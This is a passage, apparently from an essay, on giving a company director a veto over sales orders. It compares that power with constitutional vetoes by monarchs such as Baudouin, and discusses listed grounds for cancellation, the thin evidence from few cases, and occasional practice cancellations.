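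It could also copy section 35 and specify the grounds on which the director may cancel, such as a supplier's share above 40% or a failed labor inspection. The director would have to give a reason within 24 hours. This would make a cancellation look like part of the job instead of an attack on the sales team. But if the director could cancel only on the listed grounds, they couldn't act on a serious problem that nobody had thought to include. A better rule would list the obvious grounds and let the director cancel for any other serious reason they are willing to explain to the board.

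These lessons rest on very few cases. Only three of the vetoes were tried, and the one that worked had a written trigger, government support and a favorable judgment, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The cases are also unusual because people in power rarely attempt a veto they expect to fail. Many monarchs and ministers may have considered refusing a law and decided against it for that reason.

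In the constitutional cases, the people holding the veto were also paying attention. Baudouin knew which bill he objected to, and the country was discussing it. A director whose attention fades may let a bad order through long before legitimacy becomes an issue. The constitutional cases are therefore mostly evidence about the last of the four steps, whether a cancellation works once the director attempts it.

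Using a veto for practice is less disruptive in a company than under a constitution. A king who refused a harmless law every year would cause a crisis each time, while a director who cancels a doubtful order for gaskets causes a day's delay. A few such cancellations a year would test the button and make the sales manager less likely to think that directors aren't supposed to cancel orders.
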